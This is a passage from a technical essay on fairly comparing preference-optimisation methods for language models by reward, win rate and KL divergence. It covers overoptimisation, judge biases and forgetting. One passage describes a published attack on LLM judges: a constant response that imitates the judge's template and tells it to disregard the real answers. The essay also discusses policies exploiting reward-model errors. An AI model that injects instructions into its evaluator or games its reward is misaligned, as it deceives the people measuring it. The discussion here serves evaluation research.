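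Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the rise and fall of gold reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid paying for human labels on every policy, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n, and tracked the gold reward. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

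$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger reward models and more data generally give a higher peak. Best-of-n peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and reinforcement learning at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The reward formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the reference, where its slope becomes infinite, but it fits over the range that matters for finding the peak.

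Most of their PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the points on the curve come from successive stages of training. Adding a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so it acted much like stopping early. They caution that this may depend on the training settings, but it shows why step 4 uses a held-out reward, because two methods can have different curves on the training reward and the same curve on the held-out reward.

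### The warning about best-of-n

Gao and colleagues also found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. They concluded that KL isn't an adequate measure of how much optimisation the two methods do. A policy can change in ways that don't affect reward, such as preferring one greeting to another, and each of these changes adds to the KL. Best-of-n only chooses among the reference policy's own responses, so much less of its KL comes from such changes.

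At a KL distance of 8 nats, for example, best-of-n might be past its peak while PPO is still improving. Someone comparing their trends at that distance could conclude that PPO resists overoptimisation, when it has only done less optimisation so far. KL is still useful as a limit on how far the model may move, but two methods at equal KL haven't necessarily optimised equally hard against the reward model.

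Similarly, two trained methods can be at different stages. Suppose both follow the formula for reinforcement learning, method A with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.6$, and method B with $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$.

| KL (nats) | Gold gain, method A | Gold gain, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.99 (peak) | 0.66 |
| 7.4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 20.1 | 0.00 | 0.90 (peak) |

A comparison at 10 nats would favour B, because A is well past its peak there and B hasn't reached its own. But if training can be stopped at any point, A is the better choice, because its best policy gains 0.99 against B's 0.90. Matching KL at a single value can therefore mislead almost as badly as not matching it at all. A fair comparison requires the whole curve of gain against KL, including the peak if the sweep reaches it.

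### Direct alignment algorithms also have a peak

Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO overoptimises even though it trains no separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. They ran each method at seven values of β, which they describe as different KL budgets. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate replaced the gold reward.

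For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well. The fall was smaller for larger models, and IPO seemed less prone to it than the other two methods.

The win rate often began to fall before the end of one epoch. In runs with a small β, it could peak after only about a quarter of the data, then drop while KL kept rising. A comparison of final checkpoints after one epoch may therefore measure one method near its peak and another long past it. Because β affects how early the peak comes, this can happen even when the data, the learning rate and the number of steps are identical.

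The study also weakens the case that reward models alone cause overoptimisation. A plausible cause is the drift towards responses outside the preference pairs, described in the section on coefficients.

### How high a curve can go

A plot of two methods shows which earns more reward at a given KL, but both could be far below the highest reward achievable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate this frontier. They start from their result that the optimal policy's reward gain is β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL (the Jeffreys divergence). At the optimum, the log-ratio between the trained and reference policies is $r/\beta-\log Z$. Its average over the trained policy's responses is the reverse KL, and its average over the reference policy's responses is minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second average from the first therefore gives the sum of the two KLs. The $\log Z$ terms cancel,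 so this sum equals the reward gain divided by β.

The formula seems to require the optimal policy, which nobody has. Their way round this is to reweight samples from the reference policy. Draw $n$ responses to a prompt, score them, and give each a weight $w_i$ proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$, scaled so that the weights add up to one. Their estimates are then equivalent to

$$\text{gain}\approx\sum_i w_i r_i-\frac1n\sum_i r_i,\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\sum_i w_i\log(n\,w_i)$$

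Changing β changes only the weights on the responses, so one set of scored responses gives the whole frontier without any training. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for most of the frontier, and the main experiments used 10,000.

They overstate their result when they claim it disproves the idea that reward grows with the square root of KL. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, their formula gives the best policy a gain of exactly $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats. For most other reward distributions, the same rule is a good approximation near the reference policy and fails further out.

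Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, GRPO and PPO with this limit on two tasks: making Zephyr-7B respond safely to harmful prompts, and making Pythia-1B summarise Reddit posts. The table gives each method's largest reward gain within the plotted KL range, which ended at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summarisation.

| Task | Estimated limit | Best-of-n | Best GRPO run | Best PPO run |
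|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summarisation | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

GRPO reached 77% of the limit on safety and 73% on summarisation, while PPO reached 75% and 55%. The two best PPO runs on summarisation were too noisy to plot, and the run in the main figure reached only 0.187. In the plots, both algorithms are below the frontier at every distance tested.

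Noise is unlikely to explain such a gap. Five GRPO runs on summarisation are listed with identical settings, and their gains range from 0.249 to 0.277, a spread much smaller than the distance to 0.387. Tuning is harder to rule out. The sweeps had 13 runs per algorithm on safety and 15 on summarisation, and the best gain in each PPO summarisation run ranged from 0.011 to 0.214. A paper with a single PPO run could have reported almost any number in that range.

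Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that current reinforcement learning methods have a structural limitation. GRPO has at least one candidate, its usual division by the standard deviation, which makes the effective penalty vary between prompts. Reaching the frontier requires the same β on every prompt, so that one more nat of KL divergence adds the same reward on each. Even a perfectly trained GRPO model would therefore diverge too far on some prompts and too little on others. This explanation doesn't apply to PPO, which did no better.

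### Why best-of-n comes so close

Best-of-n and the estimated limit agree partly because of how the limit is estimated. With $n$ weighted samples, the estimated KL can't exceed $\log n$, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 samples. The safety curve ends at 9.14 nats, where almost all the weight must be on the single highest-scoring response. The estimated limit there is approximately the average reward of the best of 10,000 responses, which is also the reward of best-of-n with $n=10{,}000$. The true limit could be higher at this KL, which would put PPO and GRPO even further below it.

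At smaller distances, the agreement is real because best-of-n is exactly optimal for one reward and close to optimal for many others. Let $u$ again be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by $nu^{n-1}$, and the resulting policy is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective for a reward of $\log u$ with $\beta=1/(n-1)$. For example, if the reference policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-4 averages 0.800 at 0.64 nats, and no policy at that distance can average more than 0.804.

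Best-of-n is a useful baseline for any trained method because it needs no training and has few settings to get wrong. If a method's reward-KL curve is well below that of best-of-n on the same reward, the method is using more KL divergence than it needs for the reward it achieves. Best-of-n is a demanding baseline because it generates $n$ responses for every answer, while a trained model generates one.

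The reward model used to train PPO and GRPO also scored the resulting models, so the experiment shows how well each algorithm optimised that reward, but not how good the models were. Given Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty, a higher curve on that reward does not necessarily mean a higher curve on a gold reward.

### Whether DPO belongs on the plot

Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave out DPO because it doesn't use an explicit reward model. DPO can still be plotted, because the plot requires only a policy that can generate responses and assign them probabilities, and a reward to score them with. The frontier limits every policy, however it was trained. Rafailov and colleagues had already placed DPO on such a plot in 2023.

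The comparison can still be unfair if DPO learns from human labels while PPO learns from the reward model that does the scoring, because PPO is then trained directly on the evaluation metric. DPO might fall below the frontier because it optimised badly, or because the human labels disagree with the reward model.

Relabelling the data would separate these explanations. One could sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, draw the winner of each pair using the scoring reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, and train DPO on the result. With enough pairs, DPO's target would be the same reward that PPO maximises, and DPO's distance from the frontier would measure how much it loses through finite data and imperfect training. SimPO could use the same pairs. Scoring all the models with a second reward, one that neither labelled the pairs nor trained PPO, would separately test which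 method is more robust to errors in the training reward.

### Two optimisers with the same objective

A matched-KL comparison is easiest to interpret when both methods maximise reward minus the same KL penalty. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared PPO with an algorithm of their own, KLQ, that does this. KLQ learns to predict the total future reward, minus KL penalties, that follows from each token. It writes that prediction as

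$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V(s)$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token and $V(s)$ is the value of the text so far. Because the policy appears inside the prediction, fitting the prediction with a squared-error loss also trains the policy. The idea resembles DPO's, applied to single tokens and to fresh samples from the model.

Brown and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on Reddit summaries and on single-turn dialogue, varied the KL coefficient, and plotted each final model's reward on held-out prompts against its KL from the SFT model. The two algorithms had nearly identical curves on both tasks. Reward didn't rise steadily with KL, even after smoothing, and Brown and colleagues attributed most of the remaining differences to noise. They ran few repeats and used default settings that others had tuned for PPO. The plots rule out a large difference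 between the algorithms, but are too noisy to rule out a moderate one.

GPT-4o mini, however, preferred KLQ's responses at every KL coefficient tested. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ may generalise better because it handles the KL penalty in a more principled way. The evidence is thin because GPT-4o mini compared responses to only 32 prompts per dataset, with each pair shown in both orders. The prompts were the same for every coefficient, so agreement across coefficients isn't independent confirmation. For two equally good models, the win rate on 32 independent prompts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

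The curves compare models at equal KL divergence, whereas the judge compared models trained with the same KL coefficient, which may have had different KL divergences. Having the judge compare KLQ and PPO models at the same measured KL would have ruled out that difference as an explanation for its results, with little extra work.

### Giving SimPO and ORPO a curve

Training DPO at several values of β gives a curve of performance against KL, because a large β puts the optimum close to the reference model. The SimPO and ORPO losses contain no reference model, but every run still starts at a KL of zero and moves away from it. A lower learning rate, a shorter run or an earlier checkpoint gives a smaller KL. For SimPO, a smaller margin γ relative to β also reduces the gap in average log-probability between chosen and rejected responses at which the loss begins to flatten.

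Gorbatovski and colleagues drew curves for eight direct alignment algorithms. With Llama 3.1 8B, they varied β from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO, from 0.05 to 5 for SimPO, and from 0.05 to 2 for their modified version of ORPO. They tried three or four learning rates for most methods and one for SimPO. For each β, they plotted the run with the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They added smaller values of β for certain methods on some setups to extend the curves.

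On the 8-billion-parameter model, losses that compare the two responses with each other again do better in the plot, but the confidence intervals overlap. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the methods weren't clearly separated on either chat or summarisation. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the methods are equal. The reported spread around each score on the larger model was about 0.8 points, so the intervals of two methods can overlap even when their scores are 3 points apart. Still, plots like these don't support claims that one of these losses gains much more quality per nat than the others.

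ORPO and ASFT, a related loss, both use odds ratios, and their curves don't start near zero KL even at high β. Gorbatovski and colleagues explain that these losses don't tie the policy to the reference. In DPO, every pair starts with a log-ratio gap of zero, and at high β a tiny gap is enough to bring the loss close to zero. ORPO uses the policy's own odds, so if the SFT model favours the losing response, the policy has to move far enough to reverse that order, however large β is.

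The SimPO sweep on the larger model has a similar limit because it kept γ/β fixed at 0.5. Two 200-token responses therefore need a log-probability gap of 100 nats to bring the loss down to $\log 2$, whatever the value of β. Saved checkpoints from the same runs would have supplied the missing points at small distances for all these methods, so the gaps in the curves result from the researchers' choice of which setting to vary.

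Choosing runs by win rate alone may also have lowered the curves at small distances. Suppose that, at the same β, one learning rate gives a win rate of 26% at 40 nats and another gives 25% at 20 nats. Only the first would appear on the plot, although the second is arguably more useful.

The KL axis is approximate too. The responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.9 from the 40 most likely tokens. If the KL calculation had applied that cut-off to both models, the KL would be infinite as soon as the policy chose a token outside the reference's top 40. The calculation presumably used at least some untruncated probabilities, so the result may not be a KL divergence between any two policies. All methods shared this procedure, but its effect depends on how sharply each model concentrates its probability, so it may differ between methods.

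Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against the ratio of learning rate to β, and found that methods with a reference policy were generally more stable, though their best scores were no higher. A plot of best runs can't show this difference. Including a reference policy in the loss may make a good setting easier to find without raising the best scores, which would matter a great deal to a team that can do only one or two runs.

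### Is equal KL a fair test for methods that never tried to limit it?

One could object that a matched-KL comparison applies DPO's standard to SimPO. SimPO's loss does not penalise divergence from the reference model, so it would be unsurprising, and perhaps unimportant, if SimPO improved less than DPO at the same KL divergence.

The complaint is mathematically justified. If the reward is correct and training is perfect, no method can beat the KL-regularised optimum at equal KL, as the earlier example with three responses showed. The test is therefore biased towards DPO, which targets that optimum, even before any experiment is run.

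Harmless changes can also increase KL divergence. If the reference policy starts 1% of its responses with "Sure" and the trained policy always does, that alone adds 4.6 nats. A method that produces such changes because of its preference data looks inefficient on the plot, even if the model's answers are just as good and it has lost none of its abilities.

Matching KL rules out distance from the reference model as the explanation for a higher score. This is useful even to a reader who doesn't care about keeping KL small, because if distance does explain the higher score, changing β may do as well as switching methods.

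A reader with no KL budget should also compare the peaks of the two curves. If both sweeps went far enough for quality to start falling, and SimPO's peak is clearly higher, then SimPO is the better choice for that reader, even if its curve is lower at small KL distances. Restricting the comparison to distances that both methods reached would hide this. A reader who worries about lost abilities can measure the loss directly by plotting quality against the score on a set of old tasks instead of against KL.

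Because comparisons at equal KL favour KL-regularised methods, theory predicts a small lead for DPO even if SimPO's loss is just as useful in practice. A clear lead for SimPO, on a reward that neither method trained on, would be much more informative, because it would mean that DPO's handling of finite data or imperfect labels had hurt its result more than the bias had helped.

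## Which score decides the comparison

Researchers must choose a score to rank two models or plot a method's curve, and the choice can reverse the result. After Meng and colleagues released their SimPO models, users reported lower scores in maths and general knowledge. The team investigated by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at several learning rates. The table shows each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

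| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The run with the highest learning rate has the best win rate, and it is the released model. Compared with the run at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, it gained 9.1 points of win rate but lost 19.6 points on GSM8K and 7.4 on MMLU. A reader who cares about maths would choose a different learning rate and might reach a different conclusion about SimPO.

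### What each score favours

| Score | How drift affects it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Only if the reward itself falls | Methods trained directly on that reward, such as PPO and GRPO, with weak penalties |
| Held-out reward | Lowers it once the policy exploits errors in the training reward | Methods that resist overoptimisation or stop before it |
| Win rate | Only through what the judge notices | Weak penalties, and long responses if nothing corrects for length |
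| Reward − β·KL | Costs β per nat | KL-regularised methods trained at that β |
| Task accuracy | Only through the tested task | Methods whose data or loss suit that task |
| Retained capabilities | Only through the tested abilities | Small changes of any kind |

The untrained reference model has lost no capabilities, so the last score is useful only next to one that measures improvement.

The penalised objective is the only score here that penalises drift directly, so its ranking of the models depends on the penalty weight β. In the previous section's example, a DPO model had a reward of 1.0 at 5 nats and a SimPO model had 1.3 at 12 nats. With β = 0.02, SimPO wins by 1.06 to 0.90. With β = 0.1, DPO wins by 0.50 to 0.10. The two tie at β = 0.3/7, or about 0.043. A paper could report this break-even value instead of choosing β for its readers, who could then decide whether they would penalise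 each nat of drift by more or less than that.

### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data. They start from how such data arise. Someone picks a prompt, two models each write a response, and a person records which one is better. They then impose two requirements on any score that relies only on this process:

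- If there is one prompt and each model always gives the same response to it, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the tested model's response.
- If a model is a mixture of two policies, its score must be the average of their scores, weighted by how often it uses each. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of baselines.

They prove that the only scores meeting both requirements have the form

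$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline model and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ converts it to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, it is the average reward minus a constant, so a held-out reward can also qualify. Accuracy at ranking the pairs in a dataset doesn't, because the model may never write those responses.

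The averaging requirement also excludes every score with a KL term, because a mixture's KL divergence is usually smaller than the average of its parts' divergences. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that drift is harmless. The requirements imply that preference data alone can't determine how heavily to penalise each nat of drift, so the penalty weight has to come from another source. Zhang and Ranganath keep a divergence penalty during training to stop the policy from overfitting to estimated preferences.

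The theorem also doesn't specify a baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse a ranking. Munos and colleagues' example has two policies, a steady one that always earns 1 and an erratic one that earns 10 a fifth of the time and otherwise 0. Against a baseline that always earns 0, the steady policy wins 73% of comparisons and the erratic one 60%. Against a baseline that always earns 5, the steady policy wins 2% and the erratic one 20%. On AlpacaEval 2, the four starting models that Meng and colleagues used had length-controlled win rates of only 6% to 26% against the baseline. The benchmark may therefore favour models that occasionally write an excellent answer over models that are reliably decent.

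### What the win-rate argument implies for DPO

A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. One reason Zhang and Ranganath give is that the loss covers only the responses in the dataset. A policy can therefore have a low loss while giving most of its probability to a response outside the dataset, as in the earlier example. If that response is poor, the win rate is low.

Training on fresh responses from the current policy removes this problem, but the loss can still be misleading. It measures how well the policy's log-ratios predict people's choices, not how often people choose the policy's responses. Zhang and Ranganath also show that the DPO loss can fall without improving either the win rate or the divergence from the reference policy. They recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss.

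When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's margin γ, the model ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. They also found that SimPO ranks held-out pairs more accurately than DPO, and link this to SimPO's better responses. Given the result for γ, higher ranking accuracy is weak evidence of better responses.

Win rate doesn't penalise drift, so it should favour the weakest KL penalty. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia-2.8B on two preference datasets. They trained a judge model for each dataset and used it both to relabel the preferences and to score the results. The table gives RLHF's win rate over its starting model.

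| Dataset | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Anthropic HH | 54.6% | 69.4% | 63.9% | 70.5% |

Weakening the KL penalty β from 1 to 0.1 helped on both datasets, but weakening it further had no consistent effect. An imperfect reward model doesn't seem to be the main cause, because training on the judge's own preferences gave lower win rates at every β. Zhang and Ranganath blame the difficulty of optimisation. Across all their variants of RLHF, runs with a better training loss tended to have a higher win rate, but β had no statistically significant relation to win rate.

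### Comparing with the best policy inside a KL limit

Even a perfectly measured win rate can differ from what users value, because comparisons record which response someone prefers but only partly how strongly they prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much users can lose as a result when they disagree. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$. The parameter $b$, written β in the paper, describes how consistently people choose and is unrelated to a KL penalty.

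Suppose $b=5$ and there are two responses, A and B. For 60% of users, A has utility 0.4 and B has utility 0. For the other 40%, A has utility 0 and B has utility 1. The average utility is 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B. But A wins 53% of comparisons, because the sigmoid flattens at large utility differences, so the second group's strong preference raises B's win rate only slightly more than a mild one would. A method that maximises win rate would always give A and reach only 60% of the best possible average utility.

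Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best average utility $U$ achievable within a KL limit τ and the average utility of the method's policy $\hat\pi$:

$$\text{distortion}=\sup\;\frac{\max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\tau}\,U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)}$$

The supremum covers all populations of users, reference policies and limits. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. The table gives their main bounds for unlimited comparisons and large $b$.

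| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $b/2$ | About $b/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $b$, at most of order $b^2$ | At least exponential in $b$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about $b/2$ | At least about $b/2$ |

At $b=5$, the exact form of the lower bound on distortion is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility if each user makes only one comparison. With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Results are plausibly worse under a KL limit because the sizes of the fitted rewards, as well as their order, then affect how the policy changes within that limit.

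A hard KL limit also makes the comparison fair, because every method gets the same reference policy and the same limit τ, and nobody has to convert nats into units of reward. RLHF, DPO and Nash learning normally use a KL penalty, which Gölz and colleagues replaced with a limit for this reason. However, their bounds cover the worst case for a single prompt and assume a policy that can represent any distribution, so they don't show that Nash learning would beat DPO on an ordinary dataset. Gölz and colleagues also give no bound for SimPO.

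### KL as a budget or as a means

The choice of score depends partly on whether KL matters in its own right. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability survives training. On this view KL is a budget, and a method that gains the same reward with fewer nats is better. The main argument for this view is that a benchmark suite can test only a few abilities, whereas KL reflects any change in the model's responses to the measured prompts. A budget also limits how far the policy can move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

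Others treat limiting KL as a means to a good model, but limiting KL can do harm when the reference policy is poor. Meng and colleagues suggest that a smaller β worked better on Mistral-Base because holding a policy strictly to a weak reference model may not help. That reference model had a length-controlled win rate of only 8.4%, so it presumably had many behaviours that training should remove, and KL rises in the same way whether the policy loses a bad behaviour or a good one.

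A fixed KL budget also limits a weak model to a lower final accuracy. With 1 nat, a model that answers a question correctly half the time can reach 100%. One that is right 10% of the time can reach only 69%, and one that is right 1% of the time can reach only 36%.

This is a good reason to allow more drift from a weak reference model, but not to ignore drift when comparing methods. DPO and SimPO started from the same weak model, so any larger drift budget would apply to both.

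### Does KL predict lost abilities?

The budget view needs evidence that models which move further forget more. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO without a KL penalty, using dozens of settings. They measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning, most clearly in maths.

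They looked for the cause in a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many output distributions solved the task. When they plotted how much the classifier forgot about clothes against forward KL, the results for all methods and labels followed a single curve, with an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL gave an R² of 0.93, and measures of how far the weights had moved gave 0.58 at most.

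The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from a toy classifier. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which leaves 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

The paper's best evidence that distance from the original model matters more than the algorithm comes from changing the labels in a toy task. Fine-tuning on the set of correct labels closest to the original model's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

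They also tested SimPO on the chemistry task, where it behaved like fine-tuning, with a larger KL divergence than GRPO at the same accuracy. But their formula leaves out the division by response length. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, removing that division lowered SimPO's length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base from 21.5% to 11.9%. In the chemistry test, both the correct and the incorrect responses also came from outside the model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how SimPO behaves with its usual settings, and they didn't test DPO.

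Other studies find a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured KL per token on the training data for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, KUP, higher KL was associated with more forgetting of instruction following and maths. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation between KL and forgetting of instruction following was often negative. Each correlation is based on six runs. With so few, a correlation of 0.8 or more in either direction would appear about one time in twenty even if the true correlation were zero, so the negative results are a reason for caution but don't refute the link.

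The KL penalty may not explain why reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models using GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). The two settings gave a similar balance of new skill and forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because a policy that learns from its own samples may stay close to the reference without a penalty. A paper therefore can't cite its use of a penalty as evidence that the model kept its earlier abilities.

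A KL penalty can help more in supervised fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a KL coefficient of 0.001 substantially reduced forgetting and slightly improved learning of the new task. Combining the penalty with replay, which mixes in data resembling the model's earlier training data, cut forgetting by a factor of more than seven on average, with no loss of learning.

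The prompts on which researchers measure KL also matter. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that limiting KL on replayed pretraining data prevents forgetting better than ordinary next-token training on the same data. In preference training, researchers usually measure KL only on prompts like those in the preference dataset, so a model could stay close to its reference on chat prompts but still change on code.

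These results support using KL as a warning sign. A model 50 nats from the reference has probably lost more of its abilities than one 5 nats from the same reference. When the models are at 5 and 7 nats, testing those abilities directly is far more informative than comparing KL.

### SimPO and mathematics

Meng and colleagues' own tests show how much a chat score can miss. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for their four starting models.

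| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% |

SimPO lowered the maths score in every setup and was clearly worse than DPO in two of them. But DPO lost 19 points on Llama-3-Instruct, so including a reference policy in the loss didn't prevent a large drop there.

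Averaging over several benchmarks can hide such losses. SimPO lowered Llama-3-Base's score on GSM8K by almost 15 points but raised it by 14 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 62.3% to 63.4%.

Some of the drop may come from the test format, since Meng and colleagues list mismatched chat templates as a possible cause. For Llama-3-Instruct, the format is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the drop appears in two evaluation setups and depends on the learning rate.

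Whether adding a fine-tuning term to SimPO improves it depends on the score used. On Llama-3-Instruct, with preference labels from a stronger reward model, the term raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

A model can reach a high win rate without losing other abilities, though. Starting from Gemma-2-9B-it, SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, while GSM8K went from 87.4% to 88.0% and MMLU from 72.7% to 72.2%. DPO reached a win rate of 67.8% with similar results on the other two tests. Meng and colleagues don't report KL for these models, so we can't tell whether Gemma moved less than Llama or lost less ability for the same movement. The results do show that a win rate can't replace tests of whether the model has kept its other abilities.

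### Length, judges and drift

Longer responses tend to have a larger total KL divergence, and judges often prefer them. A method that makes a model wordier can therefore raise the model's win rate by moving it further from the reference model without improving its answers. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO beat DPO on raw win rate by 28.8% to 24.9%, but CPO's responses were about 80% longer. After length control, DPO led by 26.8% to 23.8%.

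Length control also decides the comparison between DPO and SimPO in the Llama-3-Instruct setup with the stronger reward model. Both had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO's responses were about 11% shorter, and it led by 53.7% to 48.2% after controlling for length. Whether SimPO won therefore depends on whether the score should adjust for length. Readers can decide for themselves if both win rates and the mean response lengths are published.

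The adjustment can't correct other faults in the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that returns the same text for every question. The text imitates the judge's prompt template. It includes an instruction to disregard the real answers, a fake instruction to output nothing, and two empty responses. The judge then tends to rate the responses as tied and pick the option assigned to the null model. A random search for a better opening string made the attack stronger.

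This constant text had a raw win rate of 76.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard. Length control raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 86.5% because the text is short. Zheng and colleagues designed the attack, and DPO or SimPO would be very unlikely to find it by training on fixed pairs. Reinforcement learning against an automatic judge is riskier because it rewards any text that fools the judge.

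Measuring KL divergence would expose this cheat. The KL divergence of a policy that always gives one response is minus the log-probability of that response under the reference policy. The text has about 200 tokens, many of them gibberish. If the reference policy gave the 200 tokens an average log-probability of −5, the divergence would be about 1,000 nats. Subtler exploits can have a much smaller divergence, such as the 0.69 nats in the earlier example of a stock response, so a small divergence doesn't rule out an inflated win rate.

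### Matching the score to the question

- To find out which algorithm better optimises the penalised objective, compare reward minus β·KL on the training reward, with the same β and reference policy. This suits PPO and GRPO but not SimPO or ORPO.
- To find out which loss makes better use of the same preferences, compare a held-out reward or a length-controlled win rate at equal KL.
- To choose between finished models, compare win rates as judged by the intended users, along with tests of the abilities they need. KL is useful here mainly as a warning about abilities that nobody tested.
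- To find out which loss does less damage, compare retained abilities at equal win rate over a range of settings. Report each ability separately, because an average can hide a large loss.
- To serve users who disagree, ask them how much each response is worth to them. Pairwise comparisons alone can't guarantee the highest average utility, however many people take part.

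## Equal tuning and enough statistical power

Two methods can share a fair score and still get an unfair comparison, because one of them ran with poor settings or because the difference between two single runs was luck. Researchers usually choose settings in one of these ways:

- With equal settings, every method runs at the same numerical values, such as β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The same β can suit one loss and cripple another.
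- With published defaults, each method runs at the values its developers recommend. Those values worked on the developers' models and data and may not work elsewhere.
- With equal tuning, the researchers search equally hard for good settings for every method, over ranges wide enough to include each method's best values, and use the same score to choose among them.

Equal tuning is the right standard for comparing losses, but it can mean the same number of runs or an equally fine grid. For DPO, sixteen runs cover four values of β at each of four learning rates. SimPO also has a margin γ, so sixteen runs cover only two or three values of each setting. More runs would make SimPO's grid as fine as DPO's, but would also raise its chance of a lucky score.

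### SimPO's lead in 2024

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other preference losses in four setups. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, including those of R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty.

| Setup | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 6.4 |
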